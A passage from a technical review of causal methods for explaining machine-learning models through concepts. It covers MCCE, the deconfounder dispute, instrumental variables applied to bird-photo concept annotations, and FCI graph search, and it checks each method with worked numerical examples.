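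MCCE was tested on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labeled for food, service, ambiance and noise. Each test hid one or two of the four concepts, covering every combination, and measured the error in the estimated effects. The table gives the average errors for Euclidean distance (L2), one of the three distance measures used.

| Explained model | Concepts hidden | S-Learner | Causal Proxy Model | MCCE |
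|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE had a lower error than the S-Learner in every row. Gao and Chen describe the S-Learner as MCCE without the pseudo-concepts, and conclude from this comparison that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from hidden concepts. MCCE also roughly matched the Causal Proxy Model, which has to be trained on pairs of original and edited reviews, while MCCE needs only unedited ones.

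### Why the pseudo-concepts leave the bias in place

The following check of that conclusion is not in the paper. It concerns the least-squares objective that Gao and Chen give for fitting their linear model. Let y be the list of outputs of f, β the coefficients on the recorded concepts, and γ those on the pseudo-concepts. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that the remaining errors are orthogonal to every column in the regression. For the recorded concepts, this means

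$$C^\top (y - C\beta - S\gamma) = 0$$

Because $C^\top S = 0$, the term with the pseudo-concepts vanishes, and

$$\beta = (C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top y$$

This is the formula for a regression on the recorded concepts alone. The result is a special case of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which describes how the coefficients on one group of variables depend on the other variables in a regression. If the two groups are orthogonal, neither affects the other's coefficients. A better encoder or more pseudo-concepts would make no difference.

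The review scorer shows what this means in practice. Take the best possible case, in which only food has labels and the encoder extracts exactly the missing concept, service. Regressing service on food gives 0.2 + 0.6A, so the pseudo-concept is the residual r = B − 0.2 − 0.6A. Substituting this into the scorer gives

$$A + 2B = 0.4 + 2.2A + 2r$$

The fitted model now reproduces every review's score exactly, but the estimated effect of food is still 2.2, while the true effect is 1. The bias came from the overlap between food and service. The projection removes that overlap from the pseudo-concept, so the regression attributes all of it to food.

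The effect error still falls because Gao and Chen define the S-Learner's estimate as the regression's prediction for the switched label minus the actual output of f. The error for each review therefore includes the regression's error in predicting that review's score. The 500 reviews with bad food illustrate this.

| Reviews with bad food | Score | True effect of good food | S-Learner | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
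| 100 with good service | 2 | 1 | 2.6 − 2 = 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 400 with bad service | 0 | 1 | 2.6 − 0 = 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average effect | | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 1.36 | 1.20 |

Both methods give an average effect of 2.2. The pseudo-concept removes the scatter around that average, which lowers the mean absolute error from 1.36 to 1.20, but it leaves the bias of 1.2 unchanged. The analyst could get the same improvement without a pseudo-concept by subtracting the regression's prediction for the original label instead of the actual score. That gives 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2 for every review.

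The lower errors on CEBaB could therefore come entirely from reduced scatter. Comparing the two methods' average signed errors would be more informative, because averaging cancels out scatter but not bias.

Gao and Chen also trained MCCE to predict the star ratings directly. Its macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that gives each class equal weight, was 0.72 with one concept hidden and 0.71 with two, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary BERT classifier. They see this as further evidence that the pseudo-concepts capture what the labels miss. That is plausible, but the review example shows that a model can recover enough information to predict perfectly and still get the effect wrong.

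The calculation assumes that the pseudo-concepts stay fixed when the analyst switches a label. Gao and Chen's formula for a single input could also mean that the analyst repeats the projection with the new label. MCCE's answer would then match that of a regression on the food label and the unprojected encoding. This answer would be correct if the encoding contained only service. But an encoding of a whole review also contains food, and if it contained enough to determine the score, the food label's estimated effect in the regression would be zero. This is a realistic risk because Gao and Chen encode the text with the final internal state of a language model, and classifiers built on such models usually compute their output from that state.

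### A substitute confounder from many causes

Researchers might also reconstruct the missing variable from patterns among the recorded causes. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, introduce the idea with a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because action films tend to feature certain actors and to earn more. Even if nobody recorded the genre, the data would still reflect it, because actors who specialise in the same genre often appear together.

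Their method, the deconfounder, first fits a factor model to the casts. This is a model with a hidden variable Z for each film that accounts for all the dependence between the actors:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_m) = \int P(z) \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(a_j \mid z)\, dz$$

Here $a_j$ records whether actor j is in the film. Given z, knowing that one actor is in the film does not help predict whether another is. The analyst then uses the fitted model to estimate z for each film from its cast, and adjusts for this estimate, the substitute confounder, as if it were a recorded variable.

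Wang and Blei stress that the analyst can test how well the factor model fits the casts, whereas the usual assumption of no hidden confounders can't be tested. Their method still needs the untestable assumption that there are no unobserved single-cause confounders. An actor's agent, for example, might place that actor only in films with large marketing budgets. The budget would then affect that actor's casting and the revenue but leave no pattern across the rest of the cast.

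Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, point out that the method also requires overlap. Overlap means that, at each value of the hidden variable, every combination of causes the analyst wants to compare has some chance of occurring.

To apply the deconfounder to restaurant reviews, we would treat the concepts as the causes and the output of f as the outcome. Suppose food, ambiance and noise have labels but service does not. A restaurant's overall quality influences all four, so the correlations among the three labeled concepts help us infer quality. Adjusting for quality would block the misleading path from food through quality to service. If only food had labels, there would be no correlations from which to infer quality.

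### The dispute over the deconfounder

The deconfounder soon drew objections. In *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, D'Amour (2019) asked how much an analyst could learn even with a perfect factor model. He argued separately for the case where the causes reveal the hidden variable partly and the case where they reveal it completely.

To illustrate the first part, suppose the analyst knows from the factor model that half of all restaurants are good. Among the reviews with a certain combination of concept labels, 80% come from good restaurants, and f classifies 60% as positive. The analyst wants to know what share f would classify as positive if every review had that combination. The answer depends on how many of the positively classified reviews came from good restaurants, which the data do not determine.

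- All the positive reviews may come from good restaurants. Then 60 of the 80 reviews from good restaurants are positive (75%), and none of the 20 from bad ones are. Since half of all restaurants are good, the answer is 37.5%.
- All 20 reviews from bad restaurants may be positive, along with 40 of the 80 from good ones (50%). The answer is then 75%.

Any value in between is also possible. D'Amour calculates such ranges for a model with six binary causes. For the most extreme combinations of causes, the range is about 0.3 or 0.7 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the direction.

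More causes would reveal the hidden variable more accurately, but the second part of the argument is that the overlap condition can then fail. If a combination of labels occurs only in good restaurants, it reveals the quality exactly, but there are no reviews from bad restaurants with the same combination, so the analyst can't tell how f would score them. D'Amour combined the two parts into a theorem. Even if the data determine the factor model uniquely, the effect is identified only if there is no confounding or the analyst restricts the form of the relationship between the outcome, the causes and the hidden variable.

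Even a fairly strong restriction may not be enough. In another of D'Amour's examples, all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The factor model does not determine the scale of the hidden variable, so the analyst can attribute more or less of the outcome to it and change the estimated effects to compensate. In one numerical case, the data were equally compatible with effects of the opposite sign and with effects nearly twice as large as the true ones. Adding more causes does not necessarily help. D'Amour describes a sequence of such problems in which each cause's effect shrinks as the number of causes grows, while the relative uncertainty stays the same.

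He also showed what can happen when an analyst ignores this problem. He generated 15,000 data points from the model with six binary causes and estimated one effect by maximum likelihood, with a weak penalty that favoured certain parameter values. Changing the penalty could move the estimate to any point in the range. When he added two proxies (further variables influenced by the hidden confounder), changing the penalty made little difference to the estimate, although estimates still varied considerably from run to run.

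Wang and Blei defended the method as sound in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), which answers a separate critique by Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen. They explain that their theorems require the causes to pinpoint the substitute confounder, which happens in the limit as the number of causes grows while the hidden variable keeps a fixed number of dimensions. They agree with their critics that the confounder is then "effectively" observed, and consider this the basis of the method. They also say that the deconfounder reduces bias but increases variance, and they advise against using it when the causes influence one another.

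If the data pinpoint the confounder, the remaining difficulty is overlap. In a second paper, *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder* (2019), D'Amour discusses how the theorems deal with it. One theorem divides the causes into two groups and requires that one group alone reveal the confounder. The analyst can then estimate the effects of the other group if those causes still vary at each value of the confounder. In the restaurant example, ambiance and noise would have to reveal quality, and good restaurants would sometimes have to serve bad food. Another theorem covers comparisons between two combinations of causes that imply the same value of the confounder.

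D'Amour notes that neither result needs a factor model to compute the effect. If quality can be inferred from ambiance and noise, the analyst can adjust for ambiance and noise directly. He sees more promise in using the factor model to test whether the causes become independent once the analyst accounts for the estimated confounder. If they remain dependent, the analyst could have reason not to proceed. But the test would be hard to carry out, because such tests can easily miss a real dependence.

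*Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models to adjust for multiple cause confounding* (2020) shows that an ordinary regression on all the causes needs weaker assumptions than the deconfounder. It also shows that errors in the substitute confounder carry over into the effect estimates, which stay wrong even with unlimited data, except in special cases.

Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, restated their theory with a more precise version of the single-cause assumption, which they credit to Imai and Jiang. They maintain that the counterexamples by Ogburn and colleagues violate the required assumptions. *Multiple Causes* (2019), a companion to the original paper, had already proved the more limited claim that, under further assumptions, the deconfounder correctly estimates effects that are identifiable.

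Despite the tone of the exchange, D'Amour's theorem does not contradict Wang and Blei's results, which add conditions that his theorem excludes. But their results depend mostly on those conditions, which are hard to satisfy in an explanation problem. CEBaB has four concepts, so an analyst who is missing one has three causes from which to infer the confounder, far fewer than the large number needed to pinpoint it. Concepts also often influence one another. For example, a noisy dining room may make the service worse. Wang and Blei advise against using their method when causes depend on one another in this way.

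### Hidden types and repeated measurements

Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, treat the hidden confounder as one of a few unrecorded types. In their introductory example, insulin lowers blood sugar, but patients who receive more of it have higher blood sugar because the type of diabetes influences both the dose and the response. Within each type, higher doses go with lower blood sugar. Nobody recorded the type, but the data are a mixture of two populations, and statisticians have methods for separating mixtures.

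If the analyst can recover how common each type is and how it responds to each treatment, they can calculate the effect by adjusting for the type. Treatment data alone are rarely enough to recover this, because one yes-or-no treatment per patient carries too little information to separate the types. Outcomes alone aren't enough either, because each type's outcomes combine the results of different treatments. Sood and Shah therefore assume that the analyst knows an upper limit on the number of values the hidden variable can take. They also assume that the mixture is identifiable, meaning no other set of types would produce the same data, and that every type has some chance of receiving each treatment.

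Their simplest working example adds repeated measurements of each unit, such as a patient observed on many occasions. On each occasion, a patient of type u receives the treatment with probability q(u). The probability of a good outcome depends on the patient's type and on that occasion's treatment. The occasions are otherwise independent. Over a long enough record, the frequency of treatment reveals the type, but the treatment still varies between occasions. This avoids the conflict in D'Amour's argument, where the same causes had to reveal the confounder and vary independently of it.

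Accuracy depends on the length of each record as well as the number of patients. If the analyst uses each patient's observed frequency to estimate the underlying probability, the error has one part that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of patients n and another that shrinks as 1/√t with the number of occasions t. Adding patients reduces only the first part. Better estimators combine information across patients, but their error still depends on t.

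A single review is a very short record, but a restaurant usually has many. Suppose there are equally many good and bad restaurants. Food and service are each good on about 89% of visits to a good restaurant and about 11% of visits to a bad one. Within each type, food and service are independent from visit to visit. These numbers reproduce the earlier table of a thousand reviews. With twenty reviews of each restaurant, an analyst who has only food labels could sort nearly all the restaurants into the right type by how often the food was good. Among the good restaurants, the average score is about 2.8 when the food is good and 1.8 when it is bad. The difference of 1 is the true effect of food on the score, and it is the same among the bad restaurants.

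The result depends on food and service being independent within each type of restaurant. On busy nights, the kitchen and the waiters may both do worse, in good restaurants as well as bad ones. The food labels would still sort the restaurants correctly but would not reveal this second confounder. If, within each type of restaurant, good service were 10 percentage points more common on visits with good food, the estimated effect of food would be 1.2 instead of 1.

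Sood and Shah list several open problems, including how to check such assumptions against data and how to handle hidden variables that vary continuously or types that overlap. Restaurant quality probably varies continuously and has overlapping types, since few restaurants are simply good or bad.

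## Using the class label as an instrument

The deconfounder and the hidden-types approach both try to recover the confounder so the analyst can adjust for it. Economists have an older approach that works without recovering the confounder. They look for an instrument, a variable that changes the supposed cause but is unrelated to the confounder. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, traces the approach to the 1920s. These methods are meant for data in which nobody can credibly treat the cause as randomly assigned, even after adjusting for the recorded variables.

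### Two-stage regression

A well-known example is the effect of education on earnings. Ability and family background influence both, and datasets rarely record them fully. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, describe how the economist David Card used living near a college as the instrument. Living near a college is linked to how much education people get, and Card assumed that it affects their earnings only through education.

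*Evaluating A Key Instrumental Variable Assumption Using Randomization Tests* (2019) lists three conditions for a valid instrument:

- Relevance. The instrument is related to the supposed cause.
- Effective random assignment. The instrument is unrelated to the hidden confounders.
- Exclusion. The instrument affects the outcome only through the supposed cause.

The data show whether the first condition holds. The second cannot be tested directly, although the data can sometimes contradict it.

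Take the review scorer A + 2B again, with labels for food (A) but not service (B). Suppose a lottery gives half of the restaurants a free cooking course. Afterwards, food is good in 60% of winners' reviews and 40% of losers', while service is good in 50% of both. The standard method, two-stage least squares, then works as follows.

1. Predict the cause from the instrument. The predicted value of A is 0.6 for winners and 0.4 for losers.
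2. Regress the outcome on the predicted cause. The average score is 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 for winners and 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4 for losers, so the slope is (1.6 − 1.4) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.

This is the true effect, whereas the comparison of averages gave 2.2. The predicted values differ only because of the lottery, which is unrelated to a restaurant's overall quality.

The lottery would also distinguish the two possible worlds that looked identical in the table of a thousand reviews. If good food itself improved the service, the course would also raise the rate of good service by 12 percentage points. The slope would then be (0.2 + 0.24) / 0.2 = 2.2, which is the correct total effect in that world.

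Small violations of exclusion can cause large errors. If the course included a lesson for waiters that raised good service from 50% to 55% among the winners, the scores would differ by 0.3, and the estimated effect would be 1.5. The error is large because the method divides by the lottery's effect on the food, which is small.

### Correcting concept annotations with the species

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) use the class label as an instrument in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*. Their method is for concept bottleneck models, which are two-part classifiers. The first part predicts concepts from the image, and the second predicts the class from those concepts alone. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation.

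To train such a model, people have to annotate the concepts in each image, and the surroundings can mislead them. In one photograph, an annotator marked a Pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back and a green upper tail. The average annotations of these concepts for that species are 0.12 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bahadori and Heckerman attribute the error to the colour of the photograph and the reflections in it. A network trained on such annotations may learn to predict a green back whenever it detects green reflections.

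In their causal model, y is the species, c the annotations, x the image and u the hidden confounder, such as the reflections. The concepts as they would be without the confounder are d, which nobody observes:

$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d$$
$$c = d + h(u)$$
$$x = f_2(u, d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x$$

The ε terms are noise. The species determines the concepts up to noise, and the confounder shifts the annotations by h(u). All of these variables except the annotations help produce the image. The method depends on the assumption that u is independent of y. It has four steps.

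1. Replace each annotation with its expected value given the species, E[c | y]. For the birds, this is the average annotation over all photographs of the species.
2. Train a network to predict these values from the image. It gives a probability distribution for each concept, because the predictions can be very uncertain.
3. Train a second network to predict the species from concept values drawn from those distributions.
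4. To explain a prediction, take the expected concept values for the image and subtract their averages over all images. Rank the concepts by the result.

The first step is supposed to remove the bias. Combining the first two equations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + \mathbb{E}[h(u) \mid y] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_d \mid y] = f_1(y) + \mathbb{E}[h(u)] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_d]$$

The second equality holds because u and the noise are independent of y. The last two terms are therefore the same for every species, so the subtraction in step 4 removes them. For example, green reflections cancel out if they are as common around cormorants as around other birds.

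The procedure differs from ordinary two-stage regression after this point. If the species is the lottery and the concepts are the food, then the image is the outcome, and the second regression should predict the image from the corrected concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman instead predict the corrected concepts from the image, arguing that the statistical strength of a link does not depend on its direction. That is true of a correlation but not of a regression coefficient, which measures the effect.

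The term $f_3(y)$ also breaks the exclusion condition, because it lets the species affect the image directly. Suppose two species differ by one unit in a concept. This difference raises some measurement of the image by 1, and the species directly adds another 2. A regression of the measurement on the corrected concept would give an effect of 3 instead of 1. Bahadori and Heckerman acknowledge both paths and deliberately prioritize the one through the concepts, so that as much information as possible flows through the bottleneck. If their independence assumption holds, their method produces cleaner annotations, but it does not estimate the causal effects of the concepts.

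### The synthetic test and the bird test

For the synthetic test, Bahadori and Heckerman generated the species, the confounder, the concepts and the image as lists of 100 numbers related by random matrices. They measured the correlation between the estimated concepts and the true ones. The bias from ordinary training persisted as the sample grew, and the correction brought the estimates closer to the true concepts.

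The correction worked best when the species and the confounder affected separate dimensions of the data. In that case, the estimates approached the true concepts as the sample grew. This makes sense because the network in step 2 still has to find the concepts in an image that also contains the confounder. But in both versions the researchers drew the confounder independently of the species, so the test confirms that the method works when its main assumption is true but doesn't show what happens when that assumption is false.

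For the test on real data, they used CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of birds with annotations for 312 concepts. They combined each yes-or-no annotation with the annotator's certainty to get a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the feature was not visible.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy for the species | 39.5% | 49.3% |
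| Correlation between image-based and label-based concept predictions, all concepts | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| The same correlation for ten colour concepts | 0.283 | 0.389 |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct species is among the model's five best guesses. The label-based prediction of a concept is its average for the species. The corrected network trains on these averages, so we would expect its predictions to move closer to them even if the averages are confounded. Part of the gain in correlation therefore results from the choice of training target.

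The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the annotations for each photograph with models trained on one list of concepts per species, chosen by majority vote. The species lists raised the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model from 58.2% to 72.6%, but they matched the annotations for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. When every photograph of a species has the same list, a network can get all the concepts right by recognising the species and looking up its list.

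Saralajew and colleagues used a model that computed each concept score from a small patch of the image, so they could trace which patch had produced a score. When the model was trained on the species lists, the patch was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head, which is distinctive, to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail. When it was trained on annotations for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The species lists came from majority votes, while Bahadori and Heckerman used averages, but both methods give every photograph of a species the same targets.

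One of Bahadori and Heckerman's examples may show the same problem. In a photograph of an ivory gull, the annotation for a green back was 0.5, and the corrected model predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06. They count this as a success, and the prediction is probably right about ivory gulls. But if the back was not visible, the model must have inferred its colour from other features, perhaps by recognising the species first. The concept would then result from the classification rather than explain it.

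Bahadori and Heckerman also tested the ranking of the concepts. They masked the lowest-ranked concepts, retrained the part that predicts the species, and repeated this with larger shares of the concepts masked. Relative to its starting value, accuracy fell less with the corrected ranking. This shows that the ranking is good at finding concepts that help to predict the species, but the test doesn't measure how much the output would change if a bird had a different back or beak. The dataset has no reference effects to check that against.

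### When the background depends on the species

The independence assumption is doubtful for bird photographs because seabirds are photographed over water more often than land birds are. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of seabird and land-bird photographs, and none of the birds has a green back. Water appears in 90% of the seabird photographs and 10% of the land-bird photographs, and its reflections raise the annotation for "green back" by one unit.

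| Photograph | Share of all photographs | True value | Original annotation | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabird over water | 45% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Seabird elsewhere | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Land bird over water | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Land bird elsewhere | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The corrected concept has a spurious gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 between seabirds and land birds. Subtracting the overall average of 0.5 gives +0.4 and −0.4, which leaves the gap unchanged. The gap equals the product in the omitted variable formula, with an impact of 1 and an imbalance of 0.8. The original annotations had the same gap, because averaging within a group cannot change the group's average. The correction removes only the variation within each group, and for seabirds away from water it replaces a correct annotation with a wrong one.

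The background alone would then help the network in step 2 predict a "green back", because the average target is 0.82 for photographs with water and 0.18 for the others.

Bahadori and Heckerman found that for 112 of the 312 concepts, a network could predict the annotations better from the image than from the species, and they suggested hidden confounding or noise as the reason. This comparison would probably miss a confounder tied to the species, because such a confounder also makes the species a better predictor, which narrows the difference. Real variation within a species, for example between males and females, could also produce the difference. The correction would erase that variation and describe the typical bird of the species instead of the one in the photograph.

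They also argue that their definition of d doesn't restrict u, since they attribute any difference between c and $f_1(y)$ to the confounder and noise. One could then count the 0.8 as part of $f_1(y)$. The equations would hold on average, but the supposedly unconfounded concept would include the effect of the water.

### Explaining an existing model

The method trains a new model and explains that model's predictions, so a hospital or employer that wants to understand a classifier it already uses would have to replace that classifier. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest that the corrected concepts could also be used with TCAV, which works on existing networks, but they don't report testing this.

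The class label would be a poor instrument for the effect of a concept on an existing model f. A bird's species changes its size, shape and colours all at once, and f may respond to any of them, so the exclusion restriction fails. In restaurant reviews, the causal direction is also wrong, because the label is the star rating and good food leads to a high rating. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that methods differ in the causal order they assume. For instance, the causal concept effect treats concepts as causes of the image, while concept bottleneck models compute the concepts from the image.

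Kim and colleagues used an instrument to study how existing networks process adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Their instrument was the resulting change in the network's internal features, and they used it to look for "causal features" that support correct classification. Because two-stage regression can be biased when the models are neural networks, they instead trained two networks against each other.

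However, an attacker chooses the change to suit the particular image and network, so the instrument is far from randomly assigned. Kim and colleagues defend it by arguing that the difference alone, without the original features, is not informative about the prediction, but this does not establish that it is unrelated to the hidden confounders. They also do not observe the causal features, so they use the correct class as the target. Their results therefore concern what would make the network predict correctly, which may differ from why it made the prediction it did.

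Other researchers let a network learn the instrument. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Causal Inference*, do this for a model that answers questions about medical images. Their training objective rewards the instrument's dependence on the model's combined features of image and question, and penalises its dependence on the hidden confounder or the answer. Nobody has recorded the confounder, so the first penalty uses a learned stand-in, and independence from the stand-in does not guarantee independence from the confounder itself. The penalty for dependence on the answer is puzzling, because a valid instrument should be associated with the outcome through the cause. In the lottery example, the winners' scores were higher by 0.2. Xu and colleagues judged their model by its accuracy on four benchmarks and by examples, not against known effects. *Instrumental Variable Learning for Chest X-ray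 Classification* (2023) also trains a new model.

Real random assignment would be more convincing. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and may favour long or confident answers regardless of quality. It proposes using randomly assigned templates, which fix an answer's format, as an instrument for quality. But a template changes the format directly, which violates exclusion if the format affects the ratings. The templates would be a better instrument for estimating how format affects the reward model's score. If random templates raised the share of answers with bullet points from 40% to 60% and the average score by 0.1, the estimated effect of bullet points would be 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. That estimate would be correct if the templates changed nothing else that affects the score.

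## Learning a causal graph that allows hidden common causes

To use an instrument, the analyst has to know in advance that it affects the output only through one concept. Sani and colleagues need less prior knowledge. They estimate a causal graph of the labelled concepts and the model's output from data, using a search that allows for hidden common causes. They then use the graph to sort the concepts into causes of the output, non-causes and undecided cases.

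They assume that the true class of an image (a disease, for example) influences the concepts, and that the concepts may influence one another. Any concept the annotators did not label may be a hidden confounder.

### How the search works

The search algorithm is Fast Causal Inference (FCI). Its input is a table in which each row lists one image's concept labels and the output of f for that image, so an auditor does not need the model's weights. The search has four steps.

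1. Connect every pair of variables with an edge.
2. Test whether the two variables in each pair are independent, first among all images, then among images that share the value of one other variable, then of two others, and so on. Delete the edge as soon as a test finds no dependence.
3. Find each case where two unconnected variables, X and Z, both have an edge to a third, W. If X and Z were independent without holding W fixed, put arrowheads at W on both edges. Further rules then orient some of the remaining edges.
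4. Put an arrowhead at the output on each of its edges, because a prediction can't change what is in the image.

The third step works because holding a common effect fixed creates a dependence, as in the example of the hospital patients, whereas holding a common cause or a mediator fixed removes one.

The result is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG, which represents all the causal graphs that would produce the same pattern of independence. An arrowhead at a variable means this variable does not cause the one at the other end. A small circle means the data don't determine whether it does.

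| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Concept → output | The concept is a cause of the output, perhaps through other variables |
| Concept ↔ output | The concept is not a cause, and an unrecorded variable influences both |
| Concept ○→ output | The concept is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |
| No edge | The two are independent once the analyst holds certain recorded variables fixed |

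For the review scorer with only food labelled, FCI would return "food ○→ score". This is correct but adds nothing to what the analyst already knew.

A definite arrow requires more labels. Suppose annotators also recorded whether the ingredients were fresh and whether the cook was experienced, which are unrelated to each other and both make good food more likely. If both are associated with the score overall, but not among reviews with the same food label, FCI draws an arrow from food to the score. If food and the score had a hidden common cause, such as how well the restaurant is run, ingredients would still be associated with the score among reviews with good food. Reviews with poor ingredients would tend to have better service and higher scores, because good food made from poor ingredients is more likely to come from a well-run restaurant.

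### Triangles that do not affect the output

Sani and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, five years after the first preprint. In a 2023 revision, they replaced their earlier simulation with one that uses images of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. Each image has a yes-or-no label that makes both kinds of bar more likely. Vertical bars also make horizontal bars more likely, and horizontal bars and circles make triangles more likely. Circles appear at random in a quarter of the images.

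In the explained model, a neural network detects the four shapes and a logistic regression predicts the label from these detections. The researchers could therefore see what the output depends on from the regression weights, which were 1.56 for horizontal bars, 1.28 for vertical bars, 0.09 for circles and 0.07 for triangles, with an intercept of −1.83. If each detection counts as 0 or 1, the sum is positive, and the model predicts "yes", exactly when it detects both bars. The model was 77.89% accurate on 20,000 images.

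The researchers then left horizontal bars off the list of concepts. Their published probabilities imply that the model answers "yes" for about 62% of the images with a triangle and 22% of those without. Comparing the averages would give triangles an effect of 0.4, although the true effect is zero.

FCI avoided this error because the circles had labels. Circles raise the share of images with a triangle from 30% to 53%, but the model answers "yes" for 36% of images whether or not they contain a circle. If triangles influenced the output, circles should influence it too. FCI therefore deletes the edge between circles and the output. Because it did so without holding triangles fixed, step 3 puts an arrowhead at the triangle end of the edge between triangles and the output, and step 4 puts one at the output end.

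The result, triangle ↔ output, is correct. The auditor can also infer from it that the list lacks a concept that affects the model's output. The circles act much like an instrument, and a two-stage regression based on them would also estimate the triangles' effect as zero. Without circle labels, the triangle's edge would have stayed undetermined.

The learned graph gives vertical bars the undecided edge (○→), even though they are a cause. The share of "yes" answers would be 0.72 higher if we added a vertical bar to every image than if we removed it from every image, counting the effect of the horizontal bars that appear as a result. The comparison of averages gives 0.80. The graph contains neither number, since it only records whether a concept may affect the output. An auditor who needs the size of the effect would still have to estimate it with another method that accounts for confounding.

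### The earlier simulation and a near cancellation

Early versions of the paper used rectangles instead of triangles. The label depended on vertical bars and circles, while horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely. Vertical bars appeared in a third of the images with a horizontal bar and in two thirds of those without one. The researchers generated 5,000 images and trained a network on the pixels, and it reached 81% accuracy on held-out images. This time they left circles off the list. FCI marked rectangles as confounded with the output (↔) and vertical bars as a possible cause (○→).

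The design fixed what the label depended on, but not what the network learned. The best possible rule, answering "yes" whenever there is a vertical bar or a circle, would be right 81.4% of the time, so the network had probably learned something close to it. If the network used exactly that rule, a search with unlimited data would go as follows.

| Pair | Association among all images | With another variable held fixed | Edge |
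|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar and output | "Yes" for 67% with the bar, 83% without | None, given vertical bars | Deleted |
| Vertical bar and rectangle | Rectangle in 62% with the bar, 67% without | None, given horizontal bars | Deleted |
| Horizontal and vertical bar | Vertical bar in 33% with a horizontal bar, 67% without | Remains | Kept |
| Horizontal bar and rectangle | Rectangle in 73% with the bar, 56% without | Remains | Kept |
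| Vertical bar and output | "Yes" for 100% with the bar, 50% without | Remains | Kept |
| Rectangle and output | "Yes" for 76% with a rectangle, 73% without | Remains | Kept |

Horizontal bars and the output became independent without rectangles being held fixed, so the graph has an arrowhead at rectangles. Vertical bars and rectangles became independent without the output being held fixed, so it also has an arrowhead at the output. The edge between rectangles and the output therefore has an arrowhead at each end, as the researchers found. No test result supports an arrowhead at vertical bars, so they remain a possible cause of the output.

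The last row of the table is a weak point because two links between rectangles and "yes" answers almost cancel. Circles make both rectangles and "yes" answers more common. But images with rectangles also have more horizontal bars, hence fewer vertical bars and fewer "yes" answers. As a result, the share of "yes" answers differs by 3 percentage points between images with and without rectangles. Among images without a vertical bar, where only the link through circles matters, the difference is 12 points (54% against 42%).

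FCI tests the overall association first and never restores a deleted edge. A test at the usual 5% level would miss the 3-point difference in about 43% of samples of 5,000 images. In those samples, the search would wrongly treat rectangles and the output as independent, and the warning about a missing concept would disappear. If the network followed the rule closely, the simulation's success was therefore partly luck.

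If the coefficient linking horizontal bars to rectangles had been about 1.3 instead of 0.75, the two links would have cancelled exactly, and even unlimited data would not have helped. FCI rules out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing link in the causal graph, not a cancellation. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues describe this assumption as a critical bottleneck and likely to be violated. They studied causal discovery with neural networks, a different family of algorithms, but FCI also depends on faithfulness.

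### The bird experiment

For their first experiment on real data, Sani and colleagues used the same collection of bird photographs as Bahadori and Heckerman. They merged species into nine groups, such as gulls and sparrows, and balanced the groups, which left 3,538 images. A network trained to recognise the groups was 86.57% accurate on test images. They combined the collection's 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 attributes with a few values each.

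The researchers drew 50 resamples of the data, ran FCI on each, and counted how often each attribute had an edge of the form → or ○→ to the output. They call this share the edge's stability. In the 2023 revision, the attributes with the most stable edges were size, eye colour and bill shape, which they consider intuitively salient for telling birds apart.

The early versions had named wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. The images, the attributes, the network's accuracy and the number of resamples stayed the same, but the threshold for the independence tests changed from 0.05 to 0.00001. The choice of threshold may therefore have determined which features appeared to matter. A figure caption in the revision still names wing shape and wing pattern as the most stable causes. Both lists sound plausible, so plausibility is weak evidence that a graph is right.

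With a threshold of 0.00001, FCI deletes an edge unless the evidence for dependence is very strong. It then treats the deletion as proof of independence and orients other edges accordingly. A test with too little data can therefore remove a real edge and also cause FCI to orient other edges wrongly.

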